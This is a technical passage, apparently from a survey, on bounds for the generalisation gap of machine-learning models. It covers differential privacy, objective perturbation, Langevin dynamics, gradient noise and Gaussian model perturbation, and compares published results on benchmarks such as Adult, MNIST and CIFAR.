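For large ε there is a better limit on the relative entropy, ε·tanh(ε/2), which Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, use in their analysis. But a direct argument does better still, and it needs no information theory. The expected loss of W on a fresh example equals the expected loss on Zᵢ of a hypothesis trained with Zᵢ replaced. Privacy limits how far that replacement can shift the output distribution, and hence the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1, to

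(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

| ε | Information per example, nats | Gap bound ε/2 | Gap bound with the sharper relative entropy | Direct gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 32 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.999 |

At ε = 0.1 all three bounds are useful. At ε = 1 they give little information about a two-class problem, and at ε = 8 they give almost none. The direct bound is never the largest of the three, so there is no advantage here in using mutual information to derive a generalisation bound from privacy.

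The direct argument also applies to single training runs, where a small I(S;W) gives only weak assurance. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) shows that the gap exceeds tanh(ε/2) by more than c with probability at most 3·exp(−2nc²/25). With 40,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the chance of a gap above 0.10 is at most about 0.1 per cent.

The conversion to I(S;W) fails for (ε, δ)-privacy, which the common Gaussian form of the method provides. An algorithm that publishes one complete record with probability δ, and otherwise ignores the data, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. If the record is a continuous measurement, I(S;W) is infinite. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) proves that I(S;W) has no effective general limit even when δ is exponentially small.

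Conditional mutual information (CMI) avoids this problem. Its selection bits are fair coin flips, and changing one replaces one training example. *Privacy Auditing* proves that an (ε, δ)-private algorithm reveals at most n(ε²/8 + δ ln 2) nats about n such flips. The CMI bound on the gap is then √(ε²/4 + 2δ ln 2), which is 0.0501 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001.

Liu and colleagues obtain much smaller information bounds when each example can take only a few values, but the reduction comes mainly from counting rather than privacy. For 1,000 yes-or-no records, an algorithm that ignores their order uses only the number of yeses, so its output can reveal at most ln 1,001 ≈ 6.9 nats. The general conversion at ε = 1 gives a bound of 500 nats. Their best formula gives about 6.8 nats, only 0.1 below the limit from counting alone.

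### Squared loss and the shifted minimum

For mean estimation with squared loss, the effect of the random term has an exact formula. Without the penalty, the objective is (w − M)² + bw/n plus a constant, where M is the sample average. Its minimum is at

W = M − b/(2n).

This is the noisy average again, so Gaussian b lowers I(S;W) and raises the population loss without changing the gap.

With the penalty included, the minimum moves to (2M − b/n)/(2 + Λ). Like the Gaussian prior in the Gibbs algorithm, the penalty shrinks the gap, here by a factor of 2/(2 + Λ) regardless of the noise. The privacy theorem doesn't cover this example, even though the information is finite, because squared loss on unbounded data has unbounded gradients. Redberg and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for a linear loss, where objective perturbation with Gaussian b is the same as adding Gaussian noise to the output.

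The two methods differ when the curvature of the loss depends on the data. To a first approximation, the random term moves the minimum by −H⁻¹b/n, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. The shift is small in directions where the data tightly constrain the weights and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Noise added to the weights after training does not vary with this curvature. In the bounds of Chaudhuri and colleagues, when Λ is small, the increase in the penalised training loss grows like 1/Λ² for output noise but only like 1/Λ for objective perturbation.

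### The cost of the penalty and the cost of the noise

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both methods on Adult, a set of demographic records for about 45,000 people, by predicting whether each person earns more than $50,000. Always answering "no" gives an error of about 25 per cent. They trained logistic regression with 105 features at ε = 0.1 and also reported the error without noise at each penalty strength, so the error due to the penalty can be separated from the error due to the noise. In the table, the error due to the penalty is the increase over the lowest noise-free error, which was 15.33 per cent at Λ = 10⁻⁷.

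| Λ | Error without noise, % | Error with noise, % | Cost of penalty, points | Cost of noise, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³·⁵ | 16.94 | 26.94 | 1.61 | 10.00 |
| 10⁻³ | 17.58 | 23.69 | 2.25 | 6.11 |
| 10⁻²·⁵ | 18.95 | 21.61 | 3.62 | 2.66 |
| 10⁻² | 23.22 | 23.05 | 7.89 | −0.17 |
| 10⁻¹·⁵ | 24.78 | 24.75 | 9.45 | −0.03 |

At the best setting for the private classifier, the penalty accounts for more of the lost accuracy than the noise does. The noise vector b can move the minimum by at most |b|/(nΛ), and a stronger penalty lowers this limit. The average length of b is 2d/ε′, where d is the number of weights, and here that is about 2,200. Since no example has a gradient longer than 1, noise of this length changes the total gradient at least as much as 2,200 extra examples whose gradients all point the same way.

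For penalties of 10⁻⁴ and below, no finite amount of noise satisfies the privacy formula, so the algorithm automatically raises the penalty. This explains why the reported errors are identical in this range. Their value of 82 per cent is puzzling, because noise with no preferred direction should give an error of about 50 per cent on average.

With the strong penalties at the bottom of the table, the classifier does little better than always answering "no", so the slightly negative values there are not evidence that noise reduces overfitting. Chaudhuri and colleagues saw a similar anomaly, where error sometimes rose as they reduced the noise. They attribute it to the imbalance between the two labels, because noise produces more false positives but fewer false negatives.

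There was little overfitting to remove. For an unpenalised logistic regression that describes the data correctly, the gap between training and population log loss is about d/n, or 0.003 here. The noise-free error also hardly changed between Λ = 10⁻¹⁰ and Λ = 10⁻⁷, then rose as the penalty grew. Privacy at ε = 0.1 guarantees that the gap in error rate is at most 5 percentage points, but it raises the classifier's population error by 6.3 points.

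The shares of the added error due to the penalty and to the noise vary with the task and the loss. On 70,000 records from KDDCup99, used to test recognition of network attacks, logistic regression had a best noise-free error of 0.16 per cent and a best private error of 1.13 per cent. The penalty accounted for 0.21 percentage points of the increase and the noise for 0.76. For a smoothed support vector machine on the same data, the error rose from 0.13 to 0.64 per cent, nearly all because of the penalty. These comparisons somewhat favour the private classifiers, because Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the best penalty by its error and did not count that choice against the privacy budget.

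Better privacy accounting has since reduced the loss of accuracy. Redberg and colleagues set the penalty and noise from fixed values that don't depend on the data. Their errors on the Adult dataset were 18.6, 16.8 and 16.0 per cent at ε = 0.1, 1 and 8, with δ = 0.00001. The last figure is close to the 15.3 per cent that Chaudhuri and colleagues obtained without noise, on differently scaled features. Redberg and colleagues define privacy in terms of adding or removing a record, and replacing one counts as two such changes, so for the bounds above their ε = 1 corresponds to as much as 2, and ε = 8 to as much as 16. Converting privacy into a generalisation bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for the most accurate of these private classifiers, even though a linear model trained on so many examples has little capacity to overfit.

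Drawing the noise only once also lets a programmer try several optimiser settings on the same perturbed objective without further loss of privacy. The usual alternative adds noise to every gradient step. At ε = 0.1, Redberg and colleagues found that its error was 18.4 per cent when they ignored the privacy lost in tuning and 21.7 per cent when they counted it.

### Inexact training and non-convex models

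Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, remove the need to find an exact minimum or add noise a second time. They run ordinary gradient descent for a fixed number of steps and show that, after enough steps, each possible output again corresponds to a single b within the region the proof uses. The number of steps required grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, times a logarithm. The extra privacy loss from stopping early then shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate of the gradient, they bound the expected increase in the penalised training loss by dσ²/(2μ), where μ is the smallest curvature, plus a term that also shrinks geometrically. The result still requires a strongly convex objective.

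Other recent work changes the noise. In *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, Cortild and Cartis (2026) replace the linear term with a random quadratic one, which adds curvature and allows weaker assumptions about the gradients. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) keeps the linear term but draws it from a different distribution. In its logistic regression tests, with ε from 0.01 to 10, this noise gave higher accuracy on every dataset than Gaussian noise at the same privacy level. *Stabilizing Private LASSO under Heterogeneous Covariates via Anisotropic Objective Perturbation* (2026) applies a random linear term to the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues had excluded the lasso penalty because it is not strongly convex.

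Non-convex models remain difficult. Watkins and Arora describe two algorithms that Neel, Roth and colleagues published in 2020. The first requires only a bounded loss for privacy, but it searches a discrete set of hypotheses, which it maps onto a sphere in one higher dimension. The second allows continuous weights if there is also a limit on how fast the loss can change, but its error bound contains a factor of d^(5/4), where d is the number of weights. This factor is 100,000 for a network with only 10,000 weights. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to achieve ε-privacy by adding noise to the training objective of a deep auto-encoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. For most deep networks, practitioners instead add noise to the gradients, and the privacy proof for that method does not require the objective to be convex or training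 to reach a minimum.

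## Adding noise to every gradient step

Objective perturbation draws one random vector b before training and keeps it. Another option is to draw a fresh vector b_t at every step and take a gradient step on Lₛ(w) + b_t·w. The gradient of that sum is ∇Lₛ(w) + b_t, so adding a fresh random linear term to the loss is the same as adding noise to the gradient. Because the fresh vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the weights jitter around the original minimum, whereas a fixed b moves the minimum.

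The standard algorithm of this kind is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Each step is

W_t = W_{t−1} − η·G_t + √(2η/β)·ξ_t,

where η is the step size, G_t is the gradient of the loss on a random example or small batch, and ξ_t is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. (With the gradient of the full training loss, the usual name is just Langevin dynamics.) The β is the inverse temperature of the Gibbs algorithm. If the steps are small and a little weight decay plays the part of the prior, the distribution of the weights drifts towards the Gibbs distribution with that β.

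### The information in each step

*Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) bounds how much such an algorithm can reveal about its data. The proof assumes that no gradient is longer than L and that the choice of examples does not depend on the current weights. It therefore does not cover an algorithm that selects examples because the current weights get them wrong.

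The final weights are one entry in the path W₁, …, W_T, so by the data-processing inequality they carry no more information about the sample than the whole path does. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the path into steps:

I(S; W₁, …, W_T) = I(S; W₁) + I(S; W₂ | W₁) + … + I(S; W_T | W₁, …, W_{T−1}).

Each term is what a new weight vector adds for someone who has already seen the earlier ones. That person knows everything in the update except the gradient move −ηG_t and the noise. With d weights and noise variance σ² in each, the mean squared length of the unknown part is at most (ηL)² + dσ². Among vectors with a given mean squared length, a Gaussian with equal variances has the highest entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the noise alone leaves at most

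(d/2)·ln(1 + (ηL)²/(dσ²)) ≤ (ηL)²/(2σ²) nats per step.

For SGLD, σ² = 2η/β, so each step adds at most ηβL²/4 to the mutual information, and the whole run adds at most TηβL²/4. With a step size of η = 0.01, T = 10,000 steps, a gradient limit of L = 1 and an inverse temperature of β = 1,000, that is up to 2.5 nats per step and 25,000 nats for the run. For n = 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is √(25,000/100,000) = 0.5, which is too large to be useful for a two-class problem.

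If the step size η_t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as was common for SGLD, the information bound grows only like ln T. Bu and colleagues applied their individual-sample bound to the same setting and tightened the resulting bound on the generalisation gap by a factor of about √(ln n).

The proof bounds the information in the whole path, so it also covers the average of the iterates or any other function of them. The bound depends on the noise distribution. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 and added to the gradient, Pensia and colleagues get a limit of T·d·ln(1 + L), which is about 693,000 nats per step for a million weights and L = 1.

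### A million weights

With Gaussian noise, the information bound does not depend on the number of weights, but the noise's effect on the training loss does. In the run above, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 to each weight. With a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 4.5, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.01 per step. The gradients can still have the larger effect if they keep pointing the same way while the noise cancels, but not easily. Over 10,000 steps, the gradients can move the weights by at most 100, while the noise alone would typically move them by about 450.

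Near a minimum, the noise and the gradient balance so that each direction adds 1/(2β) to the expected training loss, regardless of how sharply the loss curves. A million directions at β = 1,000 therefore add 500. The matching term in Pensia and colleagues' guarantee for convex losses, dσ²/(2η), is 1,000 here. Keeping the added loss to 0.05 would require a β of 10 million, and the bound on the generalisation gap for the same run would then be 50.

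Real networks are less fragile than this, since many directions are so flat that the noise doesn't reach equilibrium in them during a normal training run. But the conflict is real, even in a linear model. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) calculates the losses for linear regression and finds that the noise is harmless and the bound informative only when β is well above d and well below n. No such β exists for a model with more weights than examples.

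Their formulas also show that the noise can slightly widen the gap. With 100 weights, 10,000 examples, β = 1,000, a label-noise variance of 1, and half the squared error as the loss, gradient noise raises the expected training loss by 0.0500 and the population loss by 0.0505, ignoring the slight weight decay. The gap therefore rises from 0.0101 to 0.0106, even though the noise has made the mutual information finite rather than infinite.

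*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* points out that adding real noise makes the analysis easier but changes the algorithm and may harm training. This is one reason some theorists prefer to add the noise only in the analysis.

### Counting the same information twice

Adding a separate information term for every step also overestimates the total, because a training run uses the same data repeatedly. Consider mean estimation with Langevin dynamics, run for 10,000 steps of size 0.01 with v = 1, n = 100 and β = 50. Each step gives a weak, noisy measurement of the same sample average, so later steps add less and less information.

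| What an observer sees | Information about the sample, nats |
|---|---|
| Last weight only | 0.34 |
| Average of all the weights | 2.3 |
| Whole path | 2.3 |
| Sum of steps, each charged as if it were the first | 50 |

The true generalisation gap is 0.02 whether the algorithm outputs the last weight or the average of the weights. The average is the better estimate, with a population loss of 1.0101 compared with 1.0201 for the last weight, and it carries nearly seven times as much information about the training data.

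Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, reduced the information term in the bound by letting the observer know every training example but one, and which examples go into each batch. Before each step, the observer forecasts the update, using the average gradient of the known examples in place of the hidden one. If the batch doesn't contain the hidden example, the forecast is exact except for the noise, and the step adds nothing to the information term. If it does, the step adds ηβ/4 times the squared length of the error in the forecast gradient. This error, which they call the incoherence, is the difference between the hidden example's gradient and the average gradient of the others, divided by the batch size.

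In the run with 50,000 examples and gradients still no longer than 1, this accounting lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.05 for batches of 100, and to about 0.002 if every step uses the full training set. For batches of a single example, averaging the terms before taking the square root gives 0.5 again. On image classifiers, Negrea and colleagues measured squared incoherence 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient lengths in earlier bounds. They also warn that their bound is tightest at small step sizes and small β, where it is hard to reach a low training error with SGLD.

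The bound still grows for as long as training runs. Haghifam and colleagues addressed this by letting the observer learn as training proceeds. As in conditional mutual information (CMI), the observer knows that the hidden example is one of two candidates. The observer watches the weights move and gradually works out which candidate is influencing them. Once the guess is secure, further steps add almost nothing to the bound. On CIFAR-10, the bound stopped rising after about 600 iterations.

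Four networks were trained with Langevin dynamics, and three bounds were compared at the end of training. All figures are percentages, and the bounds are estimates from simulation.

| Network and data | Training error | True gap | Bound from gradient lengths | Bound from incoherence | Bound with learning from the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 4.3 | 0.9 | 600 | 68 | 39 |
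| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.6 | 0.6 | 245 | 21 | 13 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 8.0 | 3.7 | 599 | 83 | 41 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 9.4 | 32.9 | 20,754 | 4,113 | 63 |

The progress is obvious, but the last column is a poor guide to which network overfits more. The fully connected MNIST network and the Fashion-MNIST network have nearly the same bound, though one gap is four times the other. The bound comes within a factor of two of the actual gap only on CIFAR-10, where overfitting is severe. It is tighter there because the observer quickly identifies the hidden example when a network treats its training examples very differently from new ones, and the bound then stops growing. On MNIST, the two candidates have such similar effects that the observer does little better than guess, so the bound keeps growing by small amounts.

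### Bounds that do not grow with training time

Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, proved a bound that does not depend on how long training lasts. They assume the loss is smooth and rises steeply enough far from the origin to pull the weights back. According to the comparison by Harel and colleagues, the bound contains a factor of e^(8βC), where C is a limit on the loss, so the factor is e^8,000 when β = 1,000 and C = 1.

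Harel and colleagues removed the exponential with a short argument from thermodynamics. Suppose training starts from random weights with distribution Q, and the weight decay matches Q, so that the Gibbs distribution G with prior Q is stationary: weights that start out distributed as G stay that way. Write P_t for the distribution of the weights at time t. A noisy training step can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, and it leaves G as it was, so P_t never gets further from G than it was at the start:

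D(P_t‖G) ≤ D(Q‖G).

This is a form of the second law. Since ln(G/Q) = −β·Lₛ − ln Z, the left-hand side equals D(P_t‖Q) + β·E_{P_t}[Lₛ] + ln Z, and the right-hand side equals β·E_Q[Lₛ] + ln Z. The awkward normalising term ln Z cancels, which leaves

D(P_t‖Q) ≤ β·(E_Q[Lₛ] − E_{P_t}[Lₛ]).

The average of the left-hand side over samples is at least I(S;W_t), so the information in the weights is at most β times how much training has lowered the loss. This bound does not explicitly include the number of steps, the number of weights or the length of the gradients.

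An untrained ten-class network that gives every class about the same probability has a cross-entropy of about ln 10 ≈ 2.3. At β = 1,000 the limit is then 2,300 nats, and for n = 50,000 the bound on the gap in error rate is 0.15, regardless of the number of steps. This argument requires only that the weights do not move away from the Gibbs distribution. An earlier analysis by Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) needed the weights to get close to that distribution, which can take a very long time, and Negrea and colleagues suspect that SGLD does not get there in practice.

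The explicit bound applies to a more idealised algorithm, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, because nobody knows the stationary distribution for realistic steps and batches except in simple cases. It is also uninformative for β above roughly n. Maurer and colleagues tightened it with the area identity they used for the Gibbs algorithm. As training converges, their bound moves from β times the initial loss towards the area under the curve of training loss against β, which is much smaller when the data are easy to fit. With a convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, SGLD reached a training error of 0.3 per cent and a test error of 1.8 per cent. The bound was 20.3 per cent, a figure that again depends on a heuristic rescaling.

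Harel and colleagues got informative bounds without any rescaling on small two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and on a parity problem. "Informative" here means that the training error plus the bound on the gap was less than 0.5. They say the bounds are not very tight at the noise levels needed.

### Does gradient noise improve accuracy?

Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known controlled test in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, which did not concern information bounds. They added Gaussian noise to every gradient and let its variance decay with the training step t as c/(1 + t)^0.55, with c between 0.01 and 1. They first trained a network with 20 hidden layers on MNIST from several kinds of starting weights, with 40 runs for each setting. In some settings they also clipped the gradient, shortening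 it whenever it exceeded a set length.

| Starting weights | Clipping | Mean test accuracy without noise, % | With noise, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | No | 43.1 | 52.7 |
| Simple random | Yes | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Tuned random, first method | Yes | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Tuned random, second method | Yes | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| All zero | Yes | 10.1 | 49.7 |

Adding noise helps networks that start from poor initial weights but makes no difference to those that start from good ones. The clearest case is the last row, where all the weights start at zero. Such a network has almost no gradient to follow, so its accuracy stays at chance until something moves the weights away from zero. With noise, the best run from this start reached 94.5 per cent. Noise also made no difference in a network with only five layers.

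Mutual information can't explain these gains. With c = 0.01 and gradients of length 1, the first step can add as much as 50 nats to the bound of Pensia and colleagues on mutual information, and later steps can add more as the noise shrinks. After about 200 steps, the total passes 120,000 nats, the point at which the basic bound for MNIST becomes vacuous.

Another of their experiments reports both training and validation errors, so we can distinguish better optimisation from a smaller gap between the two. The models were memory networks, which answer questions about a short text by looking up relevant sentences. In two-stage training, the network first learns with a simplified lookup mechanism, then continues from those weights with the full mechanism.

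| Training | Noise | Training error, % | Validation error, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | No | 10.5 | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| One stage | Yes | 9.6 | 16.6 | 7.0 |
| Two stages | No | 6.2 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Two stages | Yes | 5.9 | 10.8 | 4.9 |

In one-stage training, the validation error fell by 2.9 points with noise, of which 0.9 came from a lower training error and 2.0 from a smaller gap between the two. The noise may have acted as a regulariser, or it may have led the optimiser to a better solution that also generalised better. In two-stage training, the gap grew by 0.2 points, and the tiny improvement in validation error came entirely from a lower training error. Neelakantan and colleagues mention fluctuations between runs, so I would not rely on differences this small. It does seem clear that a good start, which took only an extra training stage, helped far more than the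 noise, since it lowered the validation error by 8.6 points on its own.

Noise produced the largest gains in Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about tables by chaining arithmetic and logical operations. On tables with five columns of numbers, noise raised accuracy from 95.3 to 98.7 per cent. On a simpler version of the task, 9 of 216 training runs reached perfect test accuracy with noise, compared with 1 of 216 without it. The nine perfect runs included all three random seeds that Neelakantan and colleagues tried, so they did not depend on a single favourable seed. Dropout, which is normally used to reduce overfitting, produced no perfect runs.

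Recent theory also treats gradient noise as an aid to optimisation. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) relies on Langevin noise to prove that training a deep network converges. The noise in that proof helps the network fit its training data, whereas in the information bounds it limits how closely the network can fit them.

There is little newer evidence on the generalisation gap itself. In their small two-class experiments, Harel and colleagues found that a little noise could shrink the gap without much harm to the test error. They do not claim that more noise improves the test error, but they suggest that it helps when the labels are unlearnable. Enough noise then keeps the training error high as well, so nobody mistakes memorisation for learning. Similar controlled comparisons for large language models are hard to find. The 2015 results are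 weak evidence about these models, because modern networks start from carefully scaled weights, and noise made no difference on MNIST when the weights were scaled that way.

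## Averaging the loss over random changes to the weights

Gradient noise makes the mutual information finite, but the network then has to train with that noise. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by leaving stochastic gradient descent (SGD) unchanged and adding Gaussian noise to the weights only in the analysis. The bound then accounts for the difference between the noisy weights and the real ones. One of its terms is small when slight changes to the weights hardly alter the loss, a property called flatness. That term later inspired a method that adds noise during training.

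### Noise used only in the proof

SGD updates the weights by W_t = W_{t−1} − η·G_t, which is the SGLD step without the noise. The proof follows a noisy copy alongside them:

W̃_t = W̃_{t−1} − η·G_t + ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each weight. Both sequences use the gradient at the real weights, so the noise never affects training. After T steps, the copy equals the real weights plus Gaussian noise of variance Tσ².

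The gaps of the real weights W and the copy W̃ differ by an exact amount:

gap(W) = gap(W̃) + (rise in training loss) − (rise in population loss),

where each rise is the increase in loss when W̃ replaces W. The basic bound covers gap(W̃), because the noise makes I(S;W̃) finite. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is

|E[gap(W)]| ≤ √(I(S;W̃)/(2n)) + |E[rise in training loss] − E[rise in population loss]|.

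In mean estimation the second term is zero, because the noise raises both losses equally. The plain average therefore has the same gap as the noisy average, and any bound on one gap holds for the other. With v = 1 and n = 100, the noisy average had its lowest individual-sample bound in the earlier table, 0.028, but the noise doubled its population loss. If the noise is added only in the proof, the plain average has the same bound, and its population loss stays at 1.01.

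With SGD, the remaining task is to limit I(S;W̃). Neu and colleagues split it into steps with the chain rule, as Pensia and colleagues did for noisy training. Two Gaussians with variance σ² in each weight and centres a distance D apart have relative entropy D²/(2σ²). The information in a step therefore depends on how well an observer of the noisy path could predict the next gradient. The observer doesn't know which examples are in the batch, and doesn't know the real weights at which SGD computed the gradient. These two uncertainties give the two terms in

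I(S;W̃) ≤ sum over steps of (2η²/σ²)·(V_t + Γ_t).

V_t is the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient. Γ_t is the expected squared change in the population gradient when the accumulated noise shifts the weights.

For SGLD, Γ_t disappears because the algorithm computes its gradients at the noisy weights that the observer sees. Neu and colleagues argue that the noise instead raises SGLD's training loss. Their own bound holds for every noise level fixed in advance, so an analyst can use the level that gives the smallest bound without retraining.

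The resulting guarantees are weak. For one pass through the data in small batches, the bound does not shrink with n at the classic step size of about 1/√n. At a step size of about 1/n, it shrinks only like n^(−1/3). Moreover, n steps of that size can move the weights by little more than the length of one gradient in total. The bound also improves with larger batches, which in practice often produce worse networks. Neu and colleagues say that it is unclear whether V_t and Γ_t are the right quantities, and that their result does not explain why SGD would keep them small.

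### The trajectory term and the flatness term

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed Γ_t. They measure each batch gradient from a single fixed vector, the average gradient over independent training runs and fresh examples, so the exact position of the real weights no longer matters. Their V_t, which they call gradient dispersion, is the expected squared distance from that vector. For losses between 0 and 1 and d weights, their bound is

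|E[gap]| ≤ √( (d/4n) · sum over steps of ln(1 + η²V_t/(dσ²)) ) + |E[rise in training loss] − E[rise in population loss]|.

They call the first part the trajectory term and the second the flatness term. More noise in the proof hides the gradients better, which lowers the trajectory term, but it usually raises the flatness term because the copy moves further from the real weights.

To find the best noise level, Wang and Mao simplify both terms. They replace ln(1 + x) with x, which is never smaller. They also assume that the noise does not lower the population loss on average, so they can drop that rise from an upper bound on the gap. To second order, the rise in training loss is

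(Tσ²/2) · Tr(H),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and Tr(H) is its trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The trajectory term is now proportional to 1/σ and the flatness term to σ². At the best σ, the trajectory term is exactly twice the flatness term, and the bound is

E[gap] ≤ (3/2) · [η²T·(V₁ + … + V_T)·Tr(H)/(4n)]^(1/3).

The table shows the trade-off for a run with 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, assuming a gradient dispersion of 0.01 and a Hessian trace of 100. The noise column gives the total standard deviation per weight at the end of the run.

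| Noise in the proof | Trajectory term | Flatness term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Because of the cube root, halving the Hessian trace would lower the bound by only 21 per cent. Wang and Mao found that their estimated bound followed the trend of the measured gap as they changed the width of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Changing the learning rate moved the two terms in opposite directions, so a flatter solution does not necessarily have a lower bound.

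Dropping the rise in population loss also changes what the flatness term measures. In the exact identity, curvature matters only if it differs between the training loss and the population loss, whereas in the simplified bound any curvature of the training loss raises the bound. The case for penalising sharpness therefore depends partly on dropping the rise in population loss. For the plain average, for example, the exact flatness term is zero, while the simplified one equals the full variance of the noise.

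### Noise that adapts to the training run

The noise level in both bounds must not depend on the data, although it would be useful to put more noise on weights that barely affect the loss, or to change the noise as the gradients settle. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* allows the noise covariance at each step to depend on earlier weights, batches and gradients, but not on the current batch or the current noise. Given the past, the noise is then Gaussian with a known covariance, so the comparison at each step works much as before.

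The complication is that a noise level computed from the training history itself carries information about the data. Mutual information involves a comparison with a prediction that does not use the sample, and such a prediction may have to use a different covariance. If the true covariance is Σ and the prediction uses Σ′, the step adds up to

½ · [Tr(Σ′⁻¹Σ) − d + ln(det Σ′/det Σ)]

nats to the information bound. For a million weights whose true variances are all 1 per cent above the predicted ones, that is 25 nats per step, or about 250,000 nats over 10,000 steps. The extra cost vanishes if an observer of the noisy path can work out the covariance exactly, as with a published schedule. Even then, on some convex problems the best level of Gaussian noise leaves the bound large.

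### Gaussian model perturbation

Wang and Mao turned the flatness term into a training objective:

Lₛ(w) + ρ · E[Lₛ(w + Δ) − Lₛ(w)],

where Δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the method Gaussian model perturbation. In practice it replaces the expectation with an average over k random draws, which gives

(1 − ρ) · Lₛ(w) + ρ · [Lₛ(w + Δ₁) + … + Lₛ(w + Δ_k)]/k.

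Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and k independent noise vectors.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss at w and at each of the k perturbed weight vectors.
3. Add (1 − ρ) times the first gradient to ρ times the average of the others.
4. Take a gradient step from w itself, and discard the noise vectors.

This takes k + 1 forward passes instead of one. Wang and Mao found that training with k = 3 took only about 1.76 times as long as ordinary training, because a processor can run several passes in parallel.

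A second-order expansion shows what the objective penalises. For small Δ,

Lₛ(w + Δ) ≈ Lₛ(w) + ∇Lₛ(w)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The middle term averages to zero because Δ has mean zero. In the last term, the independent coordinates leave only the diagonal of H, so the average is (σ²/2)·Tr(H). The objective is therefore approximately

Lₛ(w) + (ρσ²/2) · Tr(H).

With Wang and Mao's settings of ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.03, a Hessian trace of 1,000 adds 0.225 to the loss. But the expansion is only a rough guide for a large network. With 10 million weights, a typical noise vector has length 95, even though each weight changes by only about 0.03.

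### Why the penalty does not limit the information

Gaussian model perturbation averages the training loss over random noise in the weights to estimate a smoothed version of that loss. This reduces the simplified flatness term, but the deployed weights carry no added noise, so the data-processing argument that limited I(S;W) for the noisy copier does not apply. If an exact average replaced the k draws, the smoothed loss would be a fixed function of the sample, and its minimum could reveal the sample as precisely as the minimum of the original loss.

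In mean estimation, smoothing the squared loss gives Lₛ(w) + ρσ², the original loss plus a constant. The output is still the sample average, so I(S;W) is still infinite, and the generalisation gap and population loss don't change. With finitely many noise draws, each gradient contains a random error of 2ρ times the average noise vector. This error acts like ordinary gradient noise, and its effect on the weights fades as the step size shrinks.

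Smoothing matters only when the curvature varies from place to place. Suppose a training loss with a single weight has two minima, both with loss zero, and the loss around each is

1 − exp(−(distance from the minimum)²/(2a²)),

with a = 0.03 for a narrow minimum and a = 0.3 for a wide one. Averaging over noise with standard deviation 0.03 raises the loss at the narrow minimum to 0.29 and at the wide one to only 0.005, so a smoothed objective favours the wide one. If the population loss has the same shape but lies 0.03 to one side, the narrow solution has a population loss of 0.39 and the wide one 0.005. This is the usual geometric argument for flatness, and it depends on the assumption that the shift is similar at both minima.

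Flatness is also linked to information more directly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a flat solution can be stored at lower numerical precision with no loss of performance, so it has a shorter description. Rounding to steps ten times as coarse saves about 2.3 nats per weight, but this saving counts in a bound on I(S;W) only if the rounded weights are deployed. The same condition applies to PAC-Bayes training, whose certificate covers only the classifier with random weights.

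### The first test on images

Wang and Mao trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and PreActResNet18, for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives VGG16's mean test accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. Adversarial model perturbation, a method from Zheng and colleagues, replaces the random change to the weights with an approximately worst-case one. MixUp trains on blends of two images.

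| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.86 | 93.68 | 72.16 |
| Dropout | 97.04 | 93.78 | 72.28 |
| MixUp | 96.91 | 94.52 | 73.19 |
| Adversarial model perturbation | 97.27 | 94.35 | 74.40 |
| Gaussian model perturbation, k = 3 | 97.18 | 94.33 | 74.45 |
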